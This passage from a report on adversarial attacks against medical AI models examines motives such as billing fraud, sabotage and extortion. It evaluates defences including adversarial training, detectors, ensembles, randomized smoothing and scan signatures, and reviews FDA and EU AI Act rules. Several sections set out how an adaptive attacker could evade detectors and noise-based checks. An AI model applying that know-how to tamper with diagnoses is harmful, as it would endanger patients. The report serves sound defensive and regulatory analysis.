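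Finding nothing in such a search would be weak evidence that no attack had happened. Adverse-event reports concern injuries and malfunctions that somebody noticed, and a diagnostic model's error on a perturbed image would look like any other error. Fraud against an insurer's claims software might never be reported to the FDA, since no device has failed and perhaps no patient has been harmed. CISA's advisories describe security flaws in particular products, such as a publicly available password, rather than recording attacks. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on press reports, so it can miss attacks that journalists don't cover.

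For an attack to appear as a confirmed case, someone has to notice the wrong output, suspect tampering, report it and then prove it:

P(confirmed record) = P(noticed) × P(suspected) × P(reported) × P(proved)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The last step is difficult because the change may be only a grey level or two, and an investigator usually needs the original image for comparison. If, purely for illustration, each step happened one time in five, one attack in 625 would produce a confirmed record. After 100 independent attacks, there would still be about an 85% chance of having no confirmed records. After 10,000, that chance would be practically zero, and the expected number of confirmed cases would be about 16.

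Finding no attacks in the records would therefore be evidence against widespread attacks, but hardly any evidence against a few careful ones. The real probabilities are unknown and surely differ between a dentist's insurance claim and a brain implant.

### Money, sabotage, extortion and targeted harm

Of these motives, only money has a long record in medical billing, and that record shows that a profitable scheme needs little technical skill. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from $509.6 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, mostly because the average price per service rose from $2,300 to $21,200. According to KFF, Medicare generally based its payments on prices that manufacturers reported, and government inspectors raised concerns about unusual billing and several instances of fraud. Much of the increase may have been legal, and none of it required fooling a classifier. CMS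 expects a fixed price to cut the spending by nearly 90% in 2026. People who want to cheat an insurer will probably keep exploiting prices and billing codes for as long as that works. If insurers close these routes and rely more on models that read images, perturbing an image will become more attractive.

Sabotage means making a model fail without needing any particular wrong answer, as a rival company or an angry former employee might want. The evidence for it comes from laboratory experiments. A universal perturbation can make a model give wrong answers for nearly every patient, and a simple sine wave made some brain-computer spellers much less accurate. The scenarios described by Finlayson and colleagues don't involve sabotage, because each cheater in them wants a particular wrong answer.

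An attack that works by going unnoticed is poorly suited to extortion, because the victim has to know about it before paying. But criminals already extort hospitals by locking their files, and they could also claim to have altered an unknown number of scans and demand money for the list. A hospital without protected copies or digital fingerprints of its original scans would find this claim hard to disprove, even if the criminals had changed nothing. Mirsky and colleagues showed that an intruder could reach scans inside one hospital, but the idea that criminals would use such access for this kind of blackmail is speculation.

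Targeted harm is the motive with the least support, and Finlayson's comparison with pacemakers is still the main argument against it. The comparison is weakened by the fact that a death caused by a false diagnosis would look like an ordinary medical error, so the lack of known cases doesn't prove that nobody has tried. But an attacker who wanted to hurt one patient would also need the doctor to follow the model, and a forged tumour that deceives the doctor directly would be more reliable than invisible noise.

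If a patient can communicate only through a brain-computer speller, a relative or carer might profit from a single false "yes" to a question about money or treatment, and a carer would already have access to the equipment. So far this is only a possibility, because the published attacks on spellers used stored recordings.

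## Tests of technical defences

Researchers have no confirmed attacks to learn from, so they test defences on attacks they build themselves. A defence can then look strong only because the attack was weak. The hardest test is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs knowing how the defence works. Some defences make the model less sensitive to small changes in the input. Others look for signs of tampering, or check that a file has not changed since the scanner made it.

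### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights θ to lower its average loss on the training data. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst altered version of each input:

min_θ E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with the maximum over all ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖∞ is its largest change to any one pixel, and E is the average over the training data. The attacker looks for the δ that maximizes the loss, and the training program approximates this search with a few steps of PGD against the current model. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images and computes new attacks for the next batch.

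Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, measured the benefit and the cost on five public sets of medical images. They used a version called TRADES, whose loss has two parts:

loss = CE(y, f(x)) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

CE is the usual penalty for a wrong answer on the clean image. KL measures how far the attack moves the model's output probabilities, and β, set to 5, controls how much that movement counts. Running ten steps of PGD for each batch increased the computation needed for training about tenfold.

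AutoAttack, then run with a budget of 4/255 (four grey levels), reduced the balanced accuracy of ordinary models to almost 0%. The table shows how the adversarially trained models did.

| Images | Clean | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 76.08% | 57.45% |
| Chest X-rays | 83.68% | 73.85% |
| Retinal OCT | 72.60% | 59.00% |
| CT slices of organs | 73.71% | 67.88% |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.75% | 64.79% |

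Defending the models lowered their accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 percentage points. An ordinary model scored 88.55% on clean tissue slides and 82.90% on clean OCT scans.

Adversarial training causes more errors on unaltered images, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If every error counts equally, it reduces the total number of errors on tissue slides only when at least 18% of the images are attacked, and on OCT scans only when at least 15% are. Hospitals are unlikely to face attacks on that scale, but the thresholds would be lower if a successful attack did far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

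### Useful but fragile features

Mouton and colleagues attribute the trade-off to nonrobust features, which are patterns that help a model predict the right label but that a small perturbation can turn into evidence for a different one. These patterns look like noise, and people generally can't recognise them.

A hypothetical example shows why a model becomes less accurate when it gives up cues that small perturbations can alter. Suppose one coarse sign of disease, such as the shape of a shadow, gives the right answer 85% of the time, and no small perturbation can alter it. The image also contains 2,500 independent texture cues. Each cue averages +0.04 in sick patients and −0.04 in healthy ones, but varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, so a single cue is almost useless. The average of all 2,500 has a standard deviation of only 0.02, so whether it is positive or negative gives the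 right answer 97.7% of the time.

An attacker who can shift every cue by 0.08 reverses the average of the texture cues, which is then right only 2.3% of the time. A model trained in the ordinary way relies on these cues because they are more accurate on clean images. Adversarial training makes the model rely more on the shadow, which is right 85% of the time with or without an attack.

To check that medical images contain such features, the researchers took training images that an ordinary model classified correctly and picked a random label for each. They altered each image with PGD until the model gave the random label, then stored the image under that label. A radiologist would see ordinary scans with wrong labels, because only the fragile features matched the labels.

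A new model trained on this set still scored 59.24% on normal, correctly labelled tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%. On chest X-rays it scored 81.62%, close to the adversarially trained model's 83.68%. The fragile features therefore carry real diagnostic information, at least within one dataset.

Adversarial training can make models more accurate on degraded images. On tissue slides with blur, noise, compression and similar faults, the ordinary model's accuracy was 24.89% and the adversarially trained model's was 45.78%. On OCT scans, the figures were 27.72% and 60.90%. Adversarial training failed to help only on chest X-rays. A clinic with variable image quality might therefore benefit from adversarial training even if nobody attacks its model. But the ordinary models weren't trained on degraded images, which takes less computation than adversarial training and might close part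 of the gap.

These experiments used images of only 32 × 32 pixels and convolutional networks of a single design. A hospital X-ray can have thousands of times as many pixels, and the worked example of a linear classifier showed that each extra pixel gives an attacker more power. The scores of 57% to 74% may therefore be hard to reproduce on full-size images.

### Adversarial training for a model that answers questions

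In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial training to Qwen3-VL-4B, a freely available vision-language model. They used 88,995 image-question pairs covering eight kinds of medical image, and kept a fifth for testing. One version of the model gives only an answer, while another writes out its reasoning first and has a second stage of training that rewards good reasoning.

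| Model | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Before medical training | 78.00% | 59.50% |
| Ordinary training, answer only | 95.43% | 26.07% |
| Ordinary training, with reasoning | 94.25% | 25.14% |
| Adversarial training, answer only | 92.77% | 82.27% |
| Adversarial training, with reasoning | 91.47% | 84.45% |

The defence lowered accuracy on clean images by less than three percentage points and lengthened training from 144 to 192 hours for each kind of image. Mouton and colleagues found a much larger drop in accuracy and a much larger increase in training time. However, there are several reasons to suspect that the attack was mild.

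The ordinary models' accuracy fell to about 25%, the level expected from guessing on questions with four options. A strong attack with full access to an undefended model usually reduces accuracy much further, as when Finlayson and colleagues drove their classifiers to 0%. Pramana and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.01 and five PGD steps, but don't give the budget or number of steps for the test. They describe the training attack as a change to the image in one place and as a change to the model's internal representation of its inputs in another. They tested only PGD attacks, a limitation they attribute to computing costs.

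They suggest that written reasoning helps a model withstand attacks, because the version with reasoning scored two points higher. But that version also had an extra stage of adversarial training, which could explain the difference by itself. Among the models with ordinary training, the one with reasoning did slightly worse under attack.

The table also shows that medical training raised clean accuracy by 16 to 17 points but left the model far more fragile. This fits the idea that fine-tuning teaches a model useful but fragile features. The comparison is rough, because the model's scores before medical training are all whole percentages for each kind of image, which suggests a smaller test.

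### Detecting altered images

A detector leaves the diagnostic model as it is and tries to recognise attacked images. Ma and colleagues built four detectors for the retinal, chest and skin models they had attacked. One uses kernel density, a measure of how closely an image resembles others that received the same label:

KD(x) = (1/N) · Σᵢ exp( −‖z(x) − z(xᵢ)‖² / σ² )

z(x) is the list of numbers that the network computes for image x near its final layer, the xᵢ are N training images of the class the network has chosen, and σ sets how close two lists must be to count as similar. An image of a real pneumothorax usually produces a list similar to those of other pneumothorax images. An attacked image may get the same label but produce a list unlike any of theirs, so its KD is low.

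The kernel density detector had an AUROC of at least 0.99 against all four attacks on all three kinds of image. A detector that used the network's internal numbers directly scored at least 0.98, and it still worked when the researchers trained it on one attack and tested it on the others. The other two detectors were less reliable, and one scored only 0.65 against FGSM on skin images.

Ma and colleagues found adversarial attacks on medical images easier to detect than attacks on everyday photographs. Medical images tend to activate a small part of the network's later layers, so a perturbation that activates other parts stands out. The attacks also shifted the network's attention from the lesion to unrelated areas.

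All of these attacks tried to fool only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can include it in the calculation:

max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ · D(x + δ)

D is the detector's suspicion score, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. The program now searches for a perturbation that raises the classifier's loss while keeping the suspicion score low. It can usually do both. The image in the earlier worked example had 50,176 pixels, and a linear detector would add only one condition, that a weighted sum of those pixels must stay the same. Real detectors are more complicated, but the attacker still has far more pixels to adjust than conditions to meet. If the detector has no useful gradient, the attacker can train a substitute that has one.

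In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used this approach to defeat ten published detectors, including one based on kernel density. Ma and colleagues warned that an attack aimed at the diseased part of an image might fool both the model and the detector. Their results show that detectors catch standard attacks on medical images, but do not establish whether detectors would catch attacks designed to evade them.

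### A detector that supposedly cannot be evaded

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) proposes a simpler detector that needs no training. It adds faint random noise to an image and runs the diagnostic model again. The noise should hardly change the output for a clean image, but for an attacked image it should push the output back towards the answer the model gave before the attack. The detector raises an alarm if the output moves by more than twice the standard deviation of the movement in clean images. It uses the median of eight noisy copies to reduce the effect of chance.

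Researchers tested a detector for attacked images on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, using three networks and four kinds of attack. With noise of strength 0.03, it caught an average of 94.8% of attacked images and falsely flagged 3.0% of clean ones. In their conclusion, the researchers refer to "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" against their method, but they never tried to craft one.

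Their argument is that noise destroys information, so it is hard to make an attack that survives it. But attackers already know how to prepare for random changes. The makers of adversarial patches allowed for random positions and angles, and the designers of *ECGadv* allowed for random delays. An attacker can handle noise η in the same way, by looking for a perturbation that works on average across many noisy copies:

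max over δ of E[ L(θ, x + δ + η, y) ], with η drawn from N(0, 0.03²)

The attacks in the test were also unusually easy to undo, because they stopped as soon as the model's answer changed. Each attacked image was therefore just past the boundary between "healthy" and "diseased", and a slight change could move it back. The PGD attacks by Finlayson and colleagues continued after the answer changed, which made the models highly confident in their wrong answers.

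The linear classifier from the worked example shows why the noise might do little against a more determined attacker. A perturbation of 0.01 per pixel, the largest that Malatyński and Jaworek-Jakowska allowed for most of their attacks, moves the score by about 2.5. Random noise of strength 0.03 typically moves it by only about 0.03, and adding the noise doesn't remove the perturbation. Deep networks are not linear, and the detector probably works only because their decision boundaries are curved. But even attacks that weren't designed to withstand noise can survive it when it is mild, as most of the adversarial ECGs made by Han and colleagues did.

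The main results exclude attacks that failed to change the model's answer. When the researchers included every chest X-ray in the test set, one network's detection rate was lower, at 86.1%. The lower rate is not necessarily a fairer measure, because missing a failed attack does no harm.

They concede that the method would be weaker against patches, but expect people to notice a patch on a radiological image. False alarms could be a bigger problem in daily use. At a rate of 3.0%, a hospital that takes 100,000 scans a year would have to deal with 3,000 false alarms and probably no real attacks.

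### ECG networks that disagree under attack

A perturbation that fools one network often fools others, so combining the predictions of several networks for the same ECG may not stop an attack. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, tried two methods of giving the networks different weaknesses. Decorrelation adds a penalty during training when one network's internal features are easy to predict from another's. Fourier partitioning gives each network a different range of frequencies from the ECG.

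The purpose is partly to recognise doubtful cases and send them to a doctor. Wiedeman and Wang measured doubt by comparing the group's average answer with the answers of its members:

I = H( average of f₁(x), …, f_K(x) ) − average of H(f₁(x)), …, H(f_K(x))

Each f is one network's list of class probabilities. H is entropy, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread out. I is zero when all the networks are confident in the same class and large when each is confident in a different one.

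They attacked all the networks in a group at once, with PGD and with the smooth attack that Han and colleagues had designed. The table shows results for the smooth attack on the single-lead PhysioNet recordings. The last column gives uncertainty accuracy, the share of cases in which the group was either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, averaged over different thresholds for "certain".

| Group of networks | Accuracy, clean | Limit 10 | Limit 50 | Limit 100 | Uncertainty accuracy, limit 50 |
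|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8% | 68.9% | 3.3% | 0.6% | 18.6% |
| Decorrelated and partitioned | 85.6% | 67.1% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 66.4% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.4% | 79.5% | 59.2% | 17.2% | 61.0% |
| Decorrelated and adversarially trained | 80.1% | 77.4% | 62.4% | 29.0% | 59.8% |

Decorrelation with partitioning barely improved accuracy under strong attacks, but the networks often disagreed when they were wrong, so a doctor would have seen many of the errors. Decorrelation added only about 10 minutes to the roughly 350 minutes needed to train each network, and partitioning added no noticeable time.

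The uncertainty figure needs careful interpretation because nearly every answer was wrong at a limit of 50, so a system that flagged every tracing as uncertain would have scored about 96%. Such a system would be useless on clean recordings, whereas the decorrelated and partitioned group scored 81.1% on them, about the same as the ordinary group.

Adversarial training preserved much more accuracy on these recordings and barely reduced accuracy on clean ones. But on 12-lead recordings with nine possible diagnoses, it cut clean accuracy from 80.3% to 58.4%. Wiedeman and Wang think the networks were too small to learn to classify both clean and attacked recordings. Decorrelation with partitioning left clean accuracy unchanged at 80.3%.

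They also simulated a clinic in which half the recordings had been attacked at various strengths. The networks classified the recordings with the least uncertain predictions and left the rest to doctors, who were assumed to be always right. The decorrelated and partitioned group let through the fewest errors on the 12-lead data. However, the attacks were designed only to make the networks wrong. An adaptive attacker would also try to push every network towards the same wrong answer, which would lower I and keep the recording from being sent to a doctor.

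### Limiting how far the output can move

Another way to protect a model is to build it so that a small change in the input can't cause a large change in the output. The usual condition, named after the mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, is

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ K · ‖x′ − x‖∞

where f is the score for one class and K is a constant. If K is 1 and the highest score leads the next one by more than 2ε, no perturbation within the budget ε can change the answer. The attacker can lower one score by at most ε and raise the other by at most ε.

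Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*, used artificial neurons that satisfy this condition with K = 1. Each compares its input x with a stored pattern w:

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b

The output is the largest single difference between x and w, plus a constant b. If no input value changes by more than ε, the output can't change by more than ε.

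Their network, CASLCNet, uses such neurons only in its final layers. Ordinary convolutional layers process the ECG first, and nothing limits how much those layers can amplify a perturbation. The guarantee therefore applies to changes in the extracted features, not to changes in the ECG itself. The team also used adversarial training and a method that suppresses features that respond mostly to attacks.

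CASLCNet's accuracy on single heartbeats fell from 92.4% on clean data to 85.3% under PGD attacks with a perturbation limit of 0.1, and to 23.2% with a limit of 0.3. The team's headline robustness score of 91.0% on this dataset is a composite that does not show the drop.

The results on 12-lead recordings look too good, which suggests that the attacks were not finding the network's weaknesses. PGD with a budget of 0.01 left accuracy at 84.9%, the same as without an attack, while a related method called MI-FGSM lowered it to 61.3% with the same budget. Even with ten times that budget, PGD lowered accuracy less than MI-FGSM had. Under the smooth attack, accuracy rose slightly as the attack got stronger, to 86.4%. The distance neurons may be part of the reason, because each one's gradient depends only on the input value with the largest difference and so gives a gradient attack little information.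 An attacker could get around this by using a substitute network with ordinary layers.

### Certified robustness

All the tests so far measure a model against particular attacks, so a better attack could always do more damage. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer for a given input. Randomized smoothing is the most widely applicable way to get one. The program makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. Pramana and colleagues give the standard formula for the size of perturbation that the answer is sure to withstand:

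R = (σ / 2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a number of standard deviations. R limits the perturbation's length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.

If σ is 0.25, which is heavy noise on a scale from 0 to 1, and 90% of the noisy copies get one answer and 10% get another, then R is about 0.32. In an image with 50,176 pixels, an attack of this length could change every pixel by 0.0014, or about a third of a grey level. Ma and colleagues needed one grey level for their attacks to succeed nearly every time. The certificate would be valid but too small to rule those attacks out.

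Pramana and colleagues presented smoothing as the second half of their defence, but they report no certified results and concede that it still takes a lot of computation for large models. The method's certificates also don't protect against a forged tumour or a patch, because both involve changes far larger than R.

*CPR* directly compares smoothing with other ECG defences, using the 12-lead PTB-XL recordings and a smooth attack. The paper's namesake method uses a mask to mark the waves that make up each heartbeat. One encoder learns to reproduce what is inside the mask, and a second learns the background. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases found with the share of positive results that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

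| Defence | Clean | Under smooth attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Median filter | 0.796 | 0.541 |
| CardioDefense, which removes noise | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| Randomized smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| *CPR* | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training on the same attack | 0.795 | 0.712 |

Adversarial training worked best and barely reduced accuracy on unaltered recordings, although it had the advantage of training on the exact attack used in the test. The noise remover did worse than no defence. A smooth perturbation looks like part of the heartbeat, so a noise filter tends to keep it.

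The paper's claim that *CPR* "matches the certified robustness" of randomized smoothing is misleading. The two methods have the same F1 score under one attack, but *CPR* provides no certificate. Its supporting proof uses a simplified version of the encoder and covers only perturbations outside the mask. An attacker would have good reason to change the heartbeat itself, as *SCAR* did by raising the ST segment, and the proof doesn't cover such changes.

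*CPR* has an advantage over smoothing because it runs the model once instead of many times. However, the paper reports no timings and no adaptive attack on the mask or the encoders. On recordings from another collection, *CPR* scored 0.541 without an attack and 0.437 under attack, compared with 0.546 and 0.392 for the undefended model.

### Defences for brain-computer interfaces

EEG varies so much between people that a model trained on one group often works poorly on a new user. Defences therefore have to cope with two problems at once. A common way to reduce the differences is to align each person's recordings before training:

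X̃ = R^(−1/2) · X

X is one recording, with a row for each electrode. R is the average of X·Xᵀ over the person's recordings, and it describes how strong each electrode's signal is and how the electrodes' signals vary together. After this step, the average of X·Xᵀ is the same for everyone.

Jia, Chen and Wu (2026), in *SAFE*, describe earlier work that used adversarial training on aligned EEG recordings and improved accuracy on both clean and attacked data. Part of the gain probably comes from the alignment, which makes the task easier, so the result doesn't show that EEG avoids the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness found in images. They also cite a benchmark by Meng and colleagues, which compared several kinds of defence for these interfaces, and a study by Gunawardena and colleagues that combined adversarial training with a detector to resist black-box attacks.

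*SAFE* itself adds privacy to the list of aims. Each person's EEG stays on a local computer, which trains a copy of the model and sends only the weights to a server. The server averages the weights and returns them for another round. During training, each computer attacks its own data with FGSM. It also perturbs the model's weights:

min over θ of max over ν of L(θ + ν), with ‖ν‖ ≤ ξ · ‖θ‖ in each layer

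Here ν is a small change to the weights and ξ limits its size. Training against the worst such change favours models whose loss stays low when the weights shift slightly. These models also tend to be less sensitive to changes in the input.

Jia and colleagues tested the method on five EEG datasets with 8 to 14 people each, including one of eight patients with ALS. They report that it was more accurate and more robust than 14 other methods, including some that pooled everyone's data. The attacks included PGD and AutoAttack, a harder test than FGSM alone. The model also needed no calibration recordings from the new user, which removes one opportunity to tamper with the training data. But because the data stay private, the server can't inspect what each participant trains on, and a dishonest participant could try to plant a backdoor. Tests with adversarial examples don't measure protection against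 backdoors.

### Signatures and watermarks

A hospital can also check that the file the model receives is the one the scanner produced. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, and changing one pixel by one grey level gives a completely different code. The hash alone isn't enough, since an intruder who alters the file can calculate a new hash. The scanner can therefore sign the hash with a secret key, producing a digital signature. Only the scanner can make this signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check. DICOM, the standard format for medical scans, supports such signatures.

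Signing the data has a great advantage over the other defences because its effectiveness doesn't depend on how sophisticated the perturbation is. An invisible change and a forged tumour both invalidate the signature. Signing doesn't reduce diagnostic accuracy and takes very little time. The table compares it with adversarial training, which can only help if the change is small and of a kind included in the model's training.

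| Attack | Signature made by the scanner | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible perturbation added to a stored scan | Exposes it | Often helps |
| Tumour added to or removed from a stored scan | Exposes it | Doesn't help |
| Raw MRI data changed before the image is built | Misses it if the scanner signs only the finished image | Unlikely to help |
| Patch on a camera lens | Misses it | Unlikely to help |
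| Signal injected at an ECG or EEG electrode | Misses it | May help if the signal is small |
| Most favourable of several honest photographs | Misses it | May help slightly |
| Backdoor planted during training | Misses it | Doesn't help |

A device's digital signature offers no protection if an attacker alters the signal before the device signs it. Ono and colleagues injected their false ECG signal before the device converted voltages into numbers, so signing those numbers would have marked the false recording as genuine. A dentist or dermatologist could defraud an insurer in a similar way by photographing a doctored picture on a screen, because the camera would sign the new photograph.

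Ordinary image processing, such as compression or cropping, also breaks a signature. The hospital then has to keep the signed original or have the software sign the new version, but an intruder who controls that software could also sign a forgery. Older scanners may not support signatures, just as some scanners in Mirsky's study could not encrypt their traffic. Scans from other hospitals would arrive unsigned for years, so staff would probably get used to accepting them.

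A watermark is a faint pattern hidden in the image or signal itself, so it remains when someone copies the data into a new file. ECGGuard, from October 2026, is an example for ECGs. A fragile watermark reveals tampering because the slightest change breaks it, but harmless compression breaks it too. A robust watermark survives compression but may also survive an adversarial perturbation, in which case it shows where the recording came from but not whether anyone has altered it. Watermarking also changes the medical data slightly, so designers need to check that it doesn't affect the diagnosis. Like a signature, a watermark can't expose an adversarial signal that was already in the recording when the device added the mark.

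### Adaptive attacks, clinical data and speed

An ordinary white-box attack on an adversarially trained model is already close to an adaptive one, because the model is the whole defence and the attacker uses its gradients. Detectors and uncertainty scores are separate from the diagnosis, so a fair test has to attack both the diagnosis and the detector or score.

| Defence | How far the attack took the defence into account | Test data |
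|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training by Mouton and colleagues | AutoAttack on the trained model | Public images of 32 × 32 pixels |
| *SafeMed-R1* | PGD only | Public images with questions |
| Detectors by Ma and colleagues | Ignored the detector | Public retinal, chest and skin images |
| Noise detector by Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska | Ignored the detector | Public X-rays, MRI scans and retinal photographs |
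| Ensembles by Wiedeman and Wang | Attacked every network but not the uncertainty score | Two public ECG collections |
| CASLCNet | Several gradient attacks, some apparently ineffective | Two public ECG collections |
| *CPR* | One smooth attack | Two public ECG collections |
| *SAFE* | Five attacks, including AutoAttack | Five EEG datasets |

The evidence is strongest for adversarial training and weakest for the two kinds of detector, even though the detectors have the highest published scores. The researchers used only stored recordings from real people, and none of them tested a defence in a working hospital.

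Speed matters most for devices that respond in real time. Adversarial training slows development but doesn't increase the time a model takes to process a scan. The noise detector needs nine runs of the model for each image, which is probably acceptable for an X-ray. Randomized smoothing may need a thousand or more. If each run takes 20 milliseconds and the computer does them one after another, a thousand runs take 20 seconds. That delay would be acceptable to a radiologist but too long for a heart monitor that has to raise an alarm.

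*SAFE* adjusts to a new user by averaging over a batch of that person's recordings, so a speller would have to collect several recordings before it could process the first one this way. Each answer also depends on the other recordings in the batch, which might let an attacker influence one command by altering a different recording.

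## What regulators require

As of October 2026, no American or European regulator requires a medical model to reach a particular score against adversarial attacks. American law requires device manufacturers to secure their products and repair security flaws, but doesn't mention adversarial examples. The European Union's AI Act mentions them, but that part of the Act won't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

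### The American statute

Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it took effect on March 29, 2023. It appears as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code and applies to any "cyber device", meaning a device that includes software, can connect to the internet and has features that an attacker could exploit. A company that asks the FDA for permission to sell such a device must do three things:

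- submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the device goes on sale
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and release patches
- list the device's software components, including open-source ones

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) counts a device as able to connect to the internet if it has a USB port, a serial port or a Bluetooth link, even if the maker never meant it to go online. Most scanners and ECG recorders probably qualify.

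The duty to release patches is hard to apply to adversarial examples, because a network's weakness to small perturbations is spread across its weights and can't be fixed like a faulty line of code. The best-tested remedy, adversarial training, often makes the model less accurate on ordinary patients. The statute doesn't define "vulnerability", so a maker could argue that this weakness is a limit of the technology rather than a flaw that needs a patch. The FDA could settle the question under section 524B, which lets it add security requirements by regulation.

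### The evidence a maker submits

The FDA's guidance explains how a company can satisfy the statute. The current edition, dated February 3, 2026, replaced one from June 2025. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes that the guidance's recommendations are non-binding, so a company may meet the law in another way.

The FDA recommends that makers submit a threat model, which sets out who might attack the device and how, and a risk assessment based on it. It also recommends submitting a list of software components and their known flaws, diagrams of every connection, and reports of security tests. One diagram should show how the maker would prevent or respond to an attack that could harm many patients at once. A universal perturbation would belong in this diagram, although the FDA's example is bedside monitors that all restart together.

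The guidance mentions AI only in passing, but some of its general advice applies to adversarial attacks. The FDA tells makers to assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter the data crossing it. Mirsky and colleagues intercepted a scan from this position inside a hospital. A maker who follows the advice can't dismiss the threat of perturbed scans by arguing that nobody could reach the files.

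A device maker cannot treat the lack of confirmed attacks as evidence that the risk is low. The FDA says that past incidents cannot show how likely a cyberattack is, so a risk assessment should be based on how easily someone could exploit a weakness.

The recommended tests are less helpful. They include "robustness", but the FDA lists it under malformed and unexpected inputs, alongside fuzz testing, which checks how a program handles corrupted data. An adversarial ECG is a valid file with plausible voltages, so a device could handle every corrupted file correctly and still misread most of the tracings altered by PGD. Penetration testers could try such an attack, but the guidance doesn't recommend it.

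The guidance asks for some numbers, such as the share of known flaws the maker has fixed and how long each fix took. These measure how quickly the maker fixes flaws, not how well its model resists attacks. The FDA also warns that cryptographic checks show whether data have changed but not whether they are valid, and the same limit applies to digital signatures on scans and ECGs.

Although the guidance is voluntary, the FDA can refuse a product over poor security. Its example is nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed to stop a newly discovered threat. If the maker's data didn't resolve the problem, the FDA would probably find the software not equivalent to the older product it was based on, which would block clearance by that route. The FDA could apply the same reasoning to a diagnostic model that fails under attack, if its reviewers asked for a test of such attacks.

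### The draft guidance on AI

The FDA addressed adversarial inputs more directly in a separate draft, released on January 6, 2025. It covers both marketing applications and the later maintenance of devices that use AI (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Its cybersecurity section lists model evasion, in which someone alters an input to make a model misclassify it, as well as data poisoning, model theft and attacks that introduce bias or a backdoor during training. Makers would have to explain how they control such threats, but the draft sets no passing threshold and does not require testing against any particular attack.

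The draft does not appear to have been finalized, and even a final version would only make recommendations. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* places the final version on the FDA's "B-list" of documents the agency intended to publish, as resources permitted, in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that Michelle Tarver, the head of the FDA's device center, said staff were still reviewing comments. On October 2, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI guidance was among the priorities for the new fiscal year.

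The FDA is at an earlier stage with generative models, such as those that answer questions about scans. The FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper about them on August 18, with comments due by October 19. Its ideas include matching scrutiny to a device's clinical importance and autonomy, and testing competence in a way loosely modelled on doctors' training. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither draft guidance nor policy. The FDA paper also raises the question of monitoring the underlying foundation model as well as the finished device. Such monitoring could matter for security, since Cong and colleagues used a public EEG encoder to attack private models built on it.

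### The AI Act and the European device rules

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers (the companies that develop or market such systems) must include measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning, attacks on confidentiality and adversarial examples, which the Act defines as inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake. The measures may prevent attacks, detect them or limit their effects.

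The words "where appropriate" leave room for judgement, and Article 15 sets no minimum score, though it calls on the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system. A hospital could therefore ask which attacks the provider ran and how large a perturbation it allowed. If the provider tested only FGSM with very small perturbations, a buyer who knows the field would recognise the test as weak.

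The EU's AI Act classes a medical AI system as high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires this approval for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so most of the imaging and ECG products that attackers might target will count as high-risk.

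The device regulations already require makers to manage risks, follow the state of the art in information security and protect devices against unauthorised access, but they don't mention adversarial examples. The AI Act adds to these duties without creating a second approval process. A maker can keep a single technical file, and the notified body checks both sets of requirements.

The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, postponed the high-risk duties to two different dates:

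| Kind of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as pricing health insurance | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that already need independent approval, such as most diagnostic software | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Medical devices generally fall under the later date, but software that sorts emergency patients by urgency might have to comply by the earlier one because it is also on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

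Devices already on the market in August 2028 will have to meet the Act's high-risk duties only if their design changes significantly after that date, so a scanner's software could stay in use for years without meeting Article 15.

Article 15 may also never apply directly to medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the device regulations that would move these devices to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk duties don't apply automatically. If lawmakers adopt it, protection against adversarial examples will depend on later rules under the device regulations.

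### Standards and their legal force

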